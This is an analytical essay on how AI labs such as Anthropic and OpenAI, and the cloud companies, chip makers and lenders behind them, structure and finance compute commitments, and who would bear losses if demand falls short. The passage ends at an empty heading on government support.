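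Termination on notice protects directly against overestimating demand, and suppliers charge for it. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the lab won't need the capacity after the first year. Under the fixed contract it pays $300 million. If it could leave after one year, it would expect to pay $100 million plus 75 percent of $200 million, or $250 million, so it could accept a price up to 20 percent higher. In general, if a lab has a probability *q* of leaving an *N*-year contract after the first year, the highest premium it should pay is

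*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)(1 − *q*)) − 1.

For a ten-year contract with the same 25 percent chance, that is 29 percent.

If the supplier can also give notice, then when demand is strong it can threaten to leave unless the lab pays the new market price. If that price is 40 percent higher, the lab expects to pay $100 million plus 75 percent of $280 million, or $310 million. The lab would have been better off with the fixed contract, even if the supplier had charged nothing extra for the right to exit.

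A right to terminate for breach protects a lab if the supplier fails to deliver what it promised. The lab normally has to give the supplier time to fix the problem before terminating. Contracts often divide capacity into blocks, called tranches, so that the lab can cancel a late block and keep the rest. But if every block arrives on time, the lab has to take them all, even if demand is weak.

Ramp schedules raise a lab's payments in steps as capacity arrives. This helps if customers come gradually, but if they come quickly, the lab has less compute at the start. The lab has also committed to larger payments later.

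Renewal and expansion options protect a lab against ordering too little, because they let it keep or add capacity on terms agreed in advance. The supplier has to hold that capacity back or risk buying it at a higher price, so it will want a fee, a higher rent or a larger initial minimum. Sometimes the supplier holds the option instead. Meta's possible obligation to buy another $14.7 billion of capacity shrinks if the provider finds another customer, so Meta would have to buy the most when nobody else wants the capacity.

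A right to resell capacity helps a lab that has overestimated its own demand if other companies still need more, but it helps much less if the whole industry has overestimated demand. The supplier may also refuse to let a customer compete with it, or keep the customer liable if the new tenant stops paying. Press coverage of Anthropic's contracts concentrates on minimum commitments and exit terms and doesn't describe any renewal, expansion or resale rights, so outsiders can't tell from it whether Anthropic has them.

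### What Anthropic owes, and when

Anthropic published its first prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The table below breaks down the total in the 10 November amendment by due date, using figures from EconoTimes.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
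| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

The payments peak in 2028 to 2030, and Anthropic's forecasts of demand are already poor for those years. The figure for the 2030s is lower, but Anthropic will presumably add to it by signing more contracts before then.

About $276 billion of the total is minimum payments that Anthropic owes three cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity. The terms below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

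| Supplier | Minimum | Contract period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, or fails to deliver a tranche (for that tranche only) |

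None of these exits helps if Anthropic has ordered too much. The Google and Amazon contracts both include true-ups, with some adjustments and exceptions. The three minimums total about $34 billion a year if spread evenly.

Microsoft's tranche clause could matter soon. The contract began in November 2026, a month after Microsoft told investors that some of the processors it rents from other companies were arriving late, as Sean notes. But Anthropic was short of compute at the time, so it would probably have preferred late processors to a cancellation.

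Anthropic would also lose access to further financing if it added compute too slowly. Zinner reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity.

### How much of the total Anthropic cannot cancel

In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic put its commitments at $895.4 billion. It said $213.8 billion of this was for arrangements that someone could still terminate or that depended on conditions such as a supplier's ability to find financing, buildings or permits (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). The other $681.6 billion, about 76 percent, is the best available estimate of what Anthropic cannot cancel unless a supplier fails.

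Even the remaining 24 percent gives Anthropic limited freedom, because many of the conditions depend on the supplier. Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, an American company that rents out AI processors, falls by $34.9 billion if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Nscale, a British data center developer, only has to make its best efforts to raise the money it needs. If Anthropic's own customers leave, it can't use either condition to get out of its commitments.

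Conditions like these could still help Anthropic in a slump. If AI demand falls across the industry, lenders will probably turn down developers like Nscale and Lambda, and the contracts may lapse at about the time Anthropic would want to end them. But lenders can also pull back when demand is strong. On 25 October Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that debt markets had almost entirely shut out companies whose revenue depends on AI data centers. Musk competes with those companies for customers, so he isn't a neutral source. If he is right, Anthropic could lose capacity in 2028 that it badly needs.

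The termination rights and conditions let Anthropic cut little of its spending in the coming year. Of the $69.8 billion it then expected to pay by September 2027, only $4.3 billion was for terminable or conditional arrangements.

Anthropic probably has more control over data centers that it fits out itself, under a program called Anthropic Direct. It secures buildings and power early but waits to order processors until, in its words, "our specific compute needs are more certain". SK hynix takes a similar approach with its factory shells. Waiting helps because processors are expensive and lose value quickly. However, Anthropic gives up its place in the queue for them and might end up with empty buildings. Once it leases the processors, it loses most of this flexibility. Forlini reports that Anthropic already owes $125.2 billion in rent on five-year leases for the program.

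### Why the press totals run from $475 billion to $900 billion

Anthropic left the total blank in its October prospectus, so reporters added up different parts of the document. Some had already published totals in September. The Information did so in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, and 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍* cited a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over ten years, taken from a confidential draft of the prospectus.

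| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn, October | Cloud contracts, with SpaceX at its maximum |
| $517 billion to $518 billion | The Information and 龙, September | Deals signed before the public prospectus |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini, October | $417 billion starting in 2026 and 2027, plus capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, October | Cloud contracts plus leases of chips |
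| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, October | A reader's estimate from the prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | Sean, 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, 10 November | The same total, updated |

Kahn's $475 billion includes "at least" $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Of that, $269.4 billion is the total of the October minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The other $120.5 billion is the most that Anthropic could pay SpaceX, so Anthropic would owe the four companies far less than $389.9 billion if it ended its SpaceX contract early.

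The $750 billion probably consists of the $475 billion, $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic Direct, and up to $150 billion for capacity on Google's own AI processors (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031. The three amounts total $750.2 billion. Forlini's total also includes the TPU capacity but starts from a different subset of contracts. She dates $417 billion of them to 31 December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the Google and Amazon deals, which were signed in March and April 2026.

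Anthropic's reported commitments rose from about $500 billion in September to $900 billion in November. Some of the increase came from new commitments, such as the extra $36 billion for SpaceX since the draft and $6.8 billion for Google between the first two versions of the public prospectus. Much of the rest probably came from counting leases that the earlier totals had left out.

The official total of $900.9 billion may leave out about $100 billion that Anthropic would owe SpaceX if it stayed in their deal to the end. Cape Fear Advisors attributes $45.8 billion of the $69.8 billion due by September 2027 to firm long-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional or terminable ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is about what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if it left at the first opportunity, so the total may count only the part of the deal that Anthropic can't escape.

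### The SpaceX contract

SpaceX first described its deal with Anthropic in its prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity came online. This would total about $45 billion over the full term. Either party could end the deal with 90 days' notice, but the final prospectus in June added that neither could give notice in the first three months.

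The companies then enlarged the deal more than once. By October, Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. The deal now consisted of two agreements, with fixed periods ending in January and March 2027, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports the same terms in the 10 November amendment.

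Anthropic could therefore leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. The split of the monthly fee between them is not public. If nearly all of the fee belonged to the agreement that ends first, Anthropic would pay about four months of full fees from December, or $12 billion. If nearly all of it belonged to the other, Anthropic would pay six months of fees, or $19 billion. Either way, Anthropic can avoid most of the $120.5 billion.

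Anthropic pays extra for the flexibility of short-term compute. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its compute bill. It told investors that this cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic would have paid about $0.8 billion extra in the quarter at a 20 percent premium, or about $1.7 billion at 50 percent. The short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations both helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

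Anthropic did not name the supplier of this short-term compute. SpaceX received $5.03 billion from its largest customer in the same quarter, and Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic.

SpaceX wanted the exit at least as much as Anthropic did. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," Musk wrote on 28 May. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that four days later SpaceX's lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers because of the shortage, or use it for its own models. The lawyers had a reason to make this sound easy, because they were arguing that SpaceX didn't depend on the contracts enough to have to publish them.

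That argument had become harder to make by the third quarter, because the customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue. At $3.1 billion a month, that customer would supply about half of SpaceX's revenue if the rest stayed the same. SpaceX would probably give up that much income only if someone else would pay more, or if it badly needed the processors to train its own models.

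Anthropic would also find it hardest to replace the compute in those circumstances. Nearly all of the payments on its $213.8 billion of conditional and terminable arrangements come after September 2027, so much of that capacity probably won't arrive before then. SpaceX could give notice on the earlier agreement eight or nine months before then, and it might get a higher price just by credibly threatening to leave.

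From spring 2027, the SpaceX contract protects Anthropic well if the company has overestimated demand, but hardly at all if it has underestimated demand. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX before any other supplier as cheaper long-term capacity arrives, which seems likely if that capacity comes on time. Dropping SpaceX would save Anthropic about $37 billion a year, more than it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft together in an average year.

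A binding contract also doesn't guarantee that a lab will get its compute. Google, Amazon and Microsoft need compute for their own AI products, and Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic could claim damages if they breached their contracts, but damages wouldn't give it the compute to train a model.

### When a binding contract is open to negotiation

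A supplier will accept less than it is due if enforcing the contract would bring in even less. Suppose a lab owes a cloud company $10 billion a year for capacity that others would rent for $6 billion. If the lab will go bankrupt unless its payments are reduced, the cloud company gains by accepting anything above $6 billion, leaving aside what it might recover in bankruptcy. The cloud company has no reason to accept a reduction if the lab can afford to pay in full.

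In late 2026, Anthropic could not credibly claim that it was unable to meet its commitments. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments on 30 September and $14.8 billion of undrawn credit. It was preparing to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before costs, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its bargaining power would grow only after it had spent much of that money.

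How far Anthropic could cut or cancel its commitments would also depend on how much each supplier needs its business. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's average yearly commitment to each of seven suppliers with that supplier's revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | about 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
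| Akamai | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Much of Nscale's planned business depends on Anthropic, so it would find it hard to refuse a request for better terms. But if Anthropic pushed too hard, Nscale might fail before it delivered anything. Anthropic owes its largest known minimum payments to Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, which could insist on full payment without much risk to themselves.

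Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it another reason to compromise. Amazon valued the stake at $238.7 billion on 30 September, more than twice the $110 billion minimum. If Anthropic were in serious trouble, Amazon could waive a year's minimum, about $11 billion, and still come out ahead if this prevented a fall of more than 5 percent in the stake's value. Google and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic. All three suppliers would probably rather postpone payments than bankrupt a company they partly own, though Anthropic might have to give them more shares or a longer contract in return.

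Renegotiation can also fail. In the 2000s the solar manufacturer SolarWorld signed take-or-pay contracts for polysilicon, the raw material for solar cells, with the American supplier Hemlock. The market price then collapsed, and SolarWorld's German subsidiary stopped buying. It argued in court that cheap, subsidized Chinese production had made the contracts impracticable. An American appeals court rejected that argument in 2017 and upheld an award of about $793 million to Hemlock. SolarWorld's parent company was insolvent by then. A lab that hopes to escape a take-or-pay contract because AI prices have collapsed could expect a similar ruling, though the supplier might still struggle to collect.

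### What OpenAI planned and what it signed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That figure included both contracts and plans at several earlier stages.

The largest contracts were with cloud companies. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of compute from Oracle over about five years. In October OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion from Microsoft, and in November it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. The three contracts total $588 billion, or 42 percent of the $1.4 trillion.

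Other announcements bound OpenAI much less. Its plan to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems began as a letter of intent, and Nvidia warned investors that the two companies might not reach a final agreement. OpenAI and Broadcom announced a term sheet for another 10 gigawatts. A company can usually abandon a plan at that stage without paying for the capacity, although it may lose its place in the queue and some credibility.

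In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, according to CNBC. Spread evenly, that is $120 billion a year over five years, about 31 percent less than the $175 billion a year implied by the original $1.4 trillion over eight years. The total fell by more than half because the period was also shorter. The real annual cut may have been smaller than 31 percent, because a growing company would have planned much of the original spending for after 2030.

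In the same month, OpenAI expanded its agreement with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years, which took its three cloud contracts to $688 billion. In September, it was still ranked ahead of Anthropic in compute deals. OpenAI seems to have scaled back its plans without reducing its signed commitments, so a larger share of its remaining plan is now binding.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended their wider partnership in April 2026, freeing OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud company and making Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive. The companies announced no change to the $250 billion purchase. The amendment lets OpenAI place future orders where they are cheapest and makes it easier to use the capacity it has already ordered from Amazon, but it doesn't reduce the minimum purchases OpenAI has already agreed to.

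OpenAI and its suppliers announced the headline sums but have not disclosed the minimum OpenAI must pay if it uses less, when it can cancel, or what it would owe if it did. The $300 billion Oracle contract could be almost entirely fixed, or it could have exit terms as broad as those in Anthropic's SpaceX deal.

### From owning data centers to renting them

OpenAI's clearest retreat was from Stargate, the joint venture it announced with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank in January 2025. The partners planned to invest $500 billion in American data centers. They argued for months over who would control the sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*. By spring 2026 OpenAI had in practice dropped the joint venture in favor of separate deals with Oracle and others. SoftBank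 agreed to own and develop a Texas data center that OpenAI would design and operate on a long lease. OpenAI now calls Stargate an "umbrella" for its compute strategy.

Renting spares OpenAI the cost of construction, which matters to a company that is losing money. But it gives OpenAI more flexibility than owning only if its leases are short or easy to transfer. An owner can sell a data center it no longer needs, while a tenant with a 15-year lease still owes the rent. The length and transfer terms of OpenAI's leases are not public either.

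In Britain, OpenAI put a planned Stargate data center on hold and blamed regulation and energy prices. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that only OpenAI's access to financing had changed. In Norway, OpenAI dropped a plan to rent a site directly from Nscale. Microsoft took over the lease, and OpenAI will rent compute there from Microsoft.

A lab can get out of an obligation if a stronger company wants the site, as happened in Norway. Nscale gained a tenant with better credit, and Microsoft gained capacity when it was short. In a slump, Microsoft would have spare capacity of its own, so OpenAI could not expect it to take over a site. OpenAI also lost some goodwill through its retreats. One person familiar with Microsoft's decision told the *Financial Times* that some partners felt "let down and misled", and another source preferred Microsoft to OpenAI as a tenant. Developers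 who share that view will probably ask OpenAI for larger deposits or firmer minimum commitments next time.

OpenAI has therefore shown that it can change its plans quickly, but not that it can cut a signed cloud contract. From mid-2027, Anthropic can stop paying SpaceX about $37 billion a year, and it can hold back orders for processors it has not yet leased. If demand falls short by more than these cuts would cover, it will have to pay for compute it doesn't need or ask its suppliers for relief. OpenAI's finances are weaker, so it might have to ask for relief sooner. It would have some leverage with Oracle, because its $300 billion contract equaled about two thirds of everything Oracle's customers had under contract in September 2025.

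## Who pays if the cloud companies have built too much?

If the cloud companies have built too much, their shareholders will probably bear most of the loss. The rest will fall on the developers, suppliers and lenders that back the AI labs and the weaker cloud companies. A company that gets out of a data center contract saves money, but it shifts the loss to the owner, who is left with an empty data center.

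The total loss shrinks only if someone else has a better use for the data center, as Microsoft did in Norway. That is unlikely if the whole industry has overbuilt.

### A short lease with a long guarantee

American data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. Hyperscalers now ask for shorter ones with options to renew, as the credit rating agency Moody's explains in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). The equipment has a useful life of four to six years, so hyperscalers would rather decide whether to renew the lease when they decide whether to buy new equipment.

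A landlord can't easily borrow billions of dollars for a specialized building when the tenant has committed to only four years' rent. To reassure the landlord's lenders, the tenant often adds a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if the building is worth less than a set amount when the lease ends.

Suppose a developer builds a site for $10 billion and leases it to a hyperscaler for four years. The hyperscaler guarantees 80 percent of the value, or $8 billion. Demand disappoints, the hyperscaler leaves, and the site sells for $5 billion. The hyperscaler owes $3 billion under the guarantee and the developer loses $2 billion, before counting rent. In general, if the site cost *C*, the guarantee is *G* and the site sells for *V*, which is less than *C*, then

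tenant pays max(*G* − *V*, 0), and owner loses *C* − max(*V*, *G*).

The developer probably borrowed most of the money. The table is for a case in which it borrowed $8 billion, put in $2 billion of its own, and had repaid none of the loan when the hyperscaler left.

| Billions of dollars | Tenant pays | Owner loses | Lenders lose | Outside guarantor pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site sells for 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
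| Site sells for 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Site sells for 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Site sells for 5, tenant is bankrupt | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Site sells for 5, tenant is bankrupt, another company backed its promise | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If the site sells for $5 billion, the losses total $5 billion, however the contracts divide them among the tenant, the owner, the lenders and the guarantor. The shareholders of these companies bear whatever the companies pay.

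The hyperscaler bears $2 billion less of the loss than it would if it owned the site, though it has presumably paid for that protection through higher rent. It bears $3 billion more than it would under an ordinary four-year lease. Giving the guarantee is also close to the opposite of a hedge, because it costs the hyperscaler most when demand for AI is weakest and the rest of its AI business is doing badly.

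The hyperscaler may not have to report any of this as a liability. Under American accounting rules, a tenant counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a chance above 70 percent. The tenant records a payment under the guarantee only if the lease will probably end and the building will probably be worth less than the guaranteed amount. A company that puts its chance of renewing at 60 percent can leave out both. Its balance sheet will show four years of rent, although it will either pay for more years or leave and risk having to pay under the guarantee.

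David Gonzales, one of the Moody's analysts, said that the hyperscalers had not "avoided a liability through structuring" and that leases on unfinished buildings were simply "yet to be on the balance sheet" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody's flags $662 billion risk*). He is right about those leases, but a guarantee can stay off the balance sheet for years after the tenant moves in. Moody's may add the guarantee's likely cost to its own measure of a company's debt, which would limit how much the tenant gains from the accounting.

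### Meta's Hyperion

Meta used this kind of lease for Hyperion, its data center in Louisiana. The site belongs to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own and finance one project, so the project's debt is not directly Meta's. Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80 percent of the venture and that it would keep 20 percent. Blue Owl's side sold about $27 billion of bonds, and the asset manager Pimco was the largest buyer.

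Meta's filings, which Moody's quotes, describe four-year leases that start in 2029 and cost about $12.3 billion in total. Meta can renew them for up to 20 years. It has also given a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years, with a threshold that starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Meta recorded no liability for the guarantee at the end of 2025, because it did not consider a payment probable.

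The threshold starts slightly above the amount of the bonds, so as long as Meta can pay, the bondholders should get most or all of their money back even if nobody wants the building. They are therefore lending largely on Meta's credit.

If Meta left after four years and the site was then worth $14 billion, Meta would owe at most $14 billion on top of the $12.3 billion in its lease commitments, for a total of $26.3 billion. Staying for 20 years at the same rent would cost $61.5 billion. Leaving early could therefore save Meta a great deal, but it could still cost more than twice the amount in its lease commitments.

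### The vehicle that bought Anthropic's chips

In spring 2026, news reports described a vehicle that would borrow roughly $36 billion to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. On 4 June, *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) reported no public confirmation that the deal had closed. Five days later, the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced that it was leading the $35 billion financing with Blackstone and several banks. The vehicle would draw the money over several years.

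Epoch AI gives the final terms of the debt. Cape Fear Advisors writes in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that the vehicle's owners reportedly provided $0.8 billion in addition to the debt.

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Supported by Broadcom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
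| Owners' equity | about $0.8 billion | None | No |

Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom covers whatever they are still owed, up to $29 billion. Any remaining proceeds go to the B investors, then to the owners.

Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the vehicle owed the full $34.5 billion, and the chips sold for $12 billion. Broadcom would pay $18 billion, the B investors would lose all $4.5 billion, and the owners would lose their $0.8 billion. The B investors would recover something only if the chips sold for more than $30 billion, or about 85 percent of what the vehicle had raised, so they are relying mainly on Anthropic to pay its rent. The vehicle will probably never owe the full amount at once, since it borrows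 in about 16 stages and repays as Anthropic pays. That would explain why Broadcom's maximum is $29 billion rather than $30 billion.

The B investors receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 investors. If the B investors would lose everything in a default, the extra interest would compensate them for a default risk of about 2.5 percent a year. On $24 billion of A2 notes, the same difference comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because the A2 investors would be repaid before the B investors even without that support.

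Broadcom's shareholders carry most of the risk that Anthropic cannot pay. Broadcom's filing describes Anthropic's use of the capacity as "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", as Cape Fear Advisors notes. Apollo buys some of the senior notes, partly through its insurer, Athene, which sells retirement products. Athene's savers would be exposed only if the chips sold for too little and Broadcom could not cover the shortfall.

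Broadcom soon did this again on a larger scale. In October 2026 a group of lenders put together $63 billion for another vehicle that will buy chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) says the company's support equals the part of the debt with the first claim on the chips. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* cites two people familiar with the deal who say that part is about $43.5 billion. About 31 percent of the financing therefore has no support from Broadcom, compared with 13 percent of the debt in the June deal. Lenders had apparently become more willing to rely on Anthropic and the chips, or Broadcom had become less willing to support the debt. Moody's had already warned that the risk to Broadcom would grow if it did several such deals in a short time.

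Anthropic pays for its buildings separately, through Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company that rents five sites from developers. The developers' project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion, which they expect to repay from Fluidstack's rent. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay to end it. In return, Google received the right to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

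Google's promise for each building at Lake Mariner starts only when that building's lease begins. Until then, the lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish construction, which is probably one reason they charge 7.75 percent.

### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Broadcom also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion (KSL, *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*). The loan could cover about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion in chip leases, and Broadcom could convert it into Anthropic shares. Anthropic is likely to be Broadcom's largest customer in 2027, accounting for about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue, according to trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (2026).

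The loan and the two guarantees total about $114.5 billion, nearly as much as the $115 billion of revenue that Broadcom expects from AI chips in fiscal 2027. Broadcom is unlikely to lose that much, even in a disaster. If Anthropic used the loan to pay rent to the vehicles, the vehicles would use the rent to repay their own lenders, so Broadcom's guarantees would shrink as the loan grew. Broadcom can also bring in another lender, and Anthropic has put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit.

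The loan may not help Anthropic much in a crisis, either. Anthropic warned investors that some kinds of default could make much of its rent due at once and also limit its use of the $42 billion to pay that rent.

A supplier with a high profit margin has a reason to take such risks. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back, records a profit of $7 billion and owns part of the lab. If the lab fails, the chip maker writes off a $10 billion stake, but its net cash loss is only the $3 billion it spent making the chips.

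The chip maker's loss depends on whether it had another buyer. During a shortage, it could have sold the same chips elsewhere for $10 billion in cash, so the failed investment cost it $10 billion. If it had spare capacity and no other buyer, the investment cost it $3 billion. Suppliers therefore have the strongest incentive to finance customers when demand is slowing, which is also when those customers are most likely to fail.

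Telephone equipment makers lost money around 2000 by financing their customers. Lucent, then one of the largest, had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing. When the telecom boom ended, many of these customers went bankrupt, and Lucent lost both loans and future sales.

Nvidia has similar ties to its customers. It owns stakes in cloud companies and rents capacity they can't fill, as trend.at reports. By October 2026, it was also reportedly negotiating a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI. If AI demand fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its stakes would lose value, and it would have to pay for more idle capacity. Nvidia's rent is a real hedge for the cloud companies because it comes in when other customers leave, but Nvidia would owe it when its own business was suffering too.

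Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic is similar. Smalera reports that Anthropic signed its ten-year cloud contract in April 2026, and that in the same agreement Amazon promised to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. The full $25 billion would cover more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon.

Critics call such deals circular, but the labs also have customers who pay with their own money, and Anthropic's revenue does not come mainly from its suppliers. Supplier financing lets a lab grow before customer revenue arrives, and it works if enough of that revenue comes. Its weakness is that so many suppliers depend on the same few labs. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies".

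### What Oracle means by "fully funded"

Oracle has less room for error than the other hyperscalers. It had about $108 billion of borrowings at the end of November 2025 and sold another $25 billion of bonds in February 2026. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB−, one step above junk, because of its growing capital expenditure, negative cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Moody's still rated it one step higher, with a negative outlook, according to FactSet (2026).

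Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years, while its $300 billion contract with OpenAI runs for about five. Even if OpenAI pays in full, Oracle will need customers to fill the buildings for another decade or more. A lease like Meta's would have let Oracle leave at about the same time as OpenAI, though Oracle would probably have had to give the landlords a guarantee.

In late October 2026 Oracle promised investors that it would cap new fundraising through 2030. It reached the cap within five days, according to Ehsan (2026), in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*. On 2 November it priced about $10 billion of new shares and $10 billion of bonds. The shares sold for $116 each, 11.2 percent below the previous closing price, as reported in EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). Oracle had to sell 86.2 million shares instead of the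 roughly 76.5 million it would have needed at the closing price, so its existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

Oracle's bonds pay between 7 and 8.65 percent. At about the same time, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds paying between 4.85 and 6.35 percent, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). The two companies' bonds may mature on different dates, but a gap of more than two percentage points suggests that lenders see Oracle as a much riskier borrower.

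On 20 November Oracle wrote that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It included vendor financing in that total and called any further talks with suppliers only "additional options". It expects its cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and to exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029 (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

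If Oracle is right, it can finish the data centers without raising more money. That reduces the risk that Oracle will run out of cash and leave OpenAI short of computing capacity, but not the risk that OpenAI will fail to pay. Because Oracle has raised the money in advance and will spend it on buildings and equipment for one customer, it will have more to lose if that customer asks for relief from its commitments. Oracle's forecast of positive cash flow presumably also depends on OpenAI's payments.

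### Can the richest companies absorb the loss?

The other four hyperscalers could survive a very large mistake. FactSet puts each company's total debt at no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Net of cash, their debt is well below the levels at which rating agencies would normally downgrade them.

A write-down would hurt companies like Microsoft less than its size suggests. If Microsoft decided that $50 billion of its servers were worthless, its reported pre-tax profit would fall by $50 billion, but it would spend no cash because it had already paid for the servers. The loss would fall on its shareholders and barely affect its lenders.

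Rent and purchase commitments are harder to absorb, since they take cash every year. Alphabet is a useful test because its commitments are the largest. By ServerNews' figures, it spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, about $9 billion more than its operations brought in. That means its operations produced around $42 billion in the quarter, or about $169 billion a year at that rate. Alphabet has $213 billion of purchase commitments due within 12 months. If it paid for all of them and ordered nothing else, its cash from operations would fall about $44 billion short.

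Alphabet could raise that much. In June 2026 it arranged share sales of $84.75 billion, including $44.75 billion for general purposes such as AI. The calculation leaves out leases and other bills, and a collapse in AI demand would also reduce the $169 billion, some of which comes from labs. Alphabet would probably have to give up share buybacks and borrow for a year or two, but it would be in no danger of bankruptcy.

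The four companies' finances are becoming less comfortable, though. The increase in the five hyperscalers' debt equaled 9 percent of their capital expenditure in fiscal 2024 and 32 percent in the year to mid-2026, when they owed about $700 billion. In one week around the start of November 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google announced plans to raise more than $131 billion. Amazon accounted for about $80 billion of this, with a credit line for equipment deliveries in 2027 and 2028. The companies have arranged some of this money before they need it, which protects them if lenders later become nervous.

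Lenders had already become nervous about weaker companies. CoreWeave, a neocloud that rents Nvidia chips to AI companies, had issued bonds at 9.67 percent, and by November their yield had jumped to as much as 15 percent. A company that has to pay 15 percent for new debt may be unable to refinance its old debt, even if its data centers are busy. If demand falls, the rich hyperscalers could buy capacity cheaply from such companies, whose shareholders and lenders would bear the losses.

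### Would governments pay?

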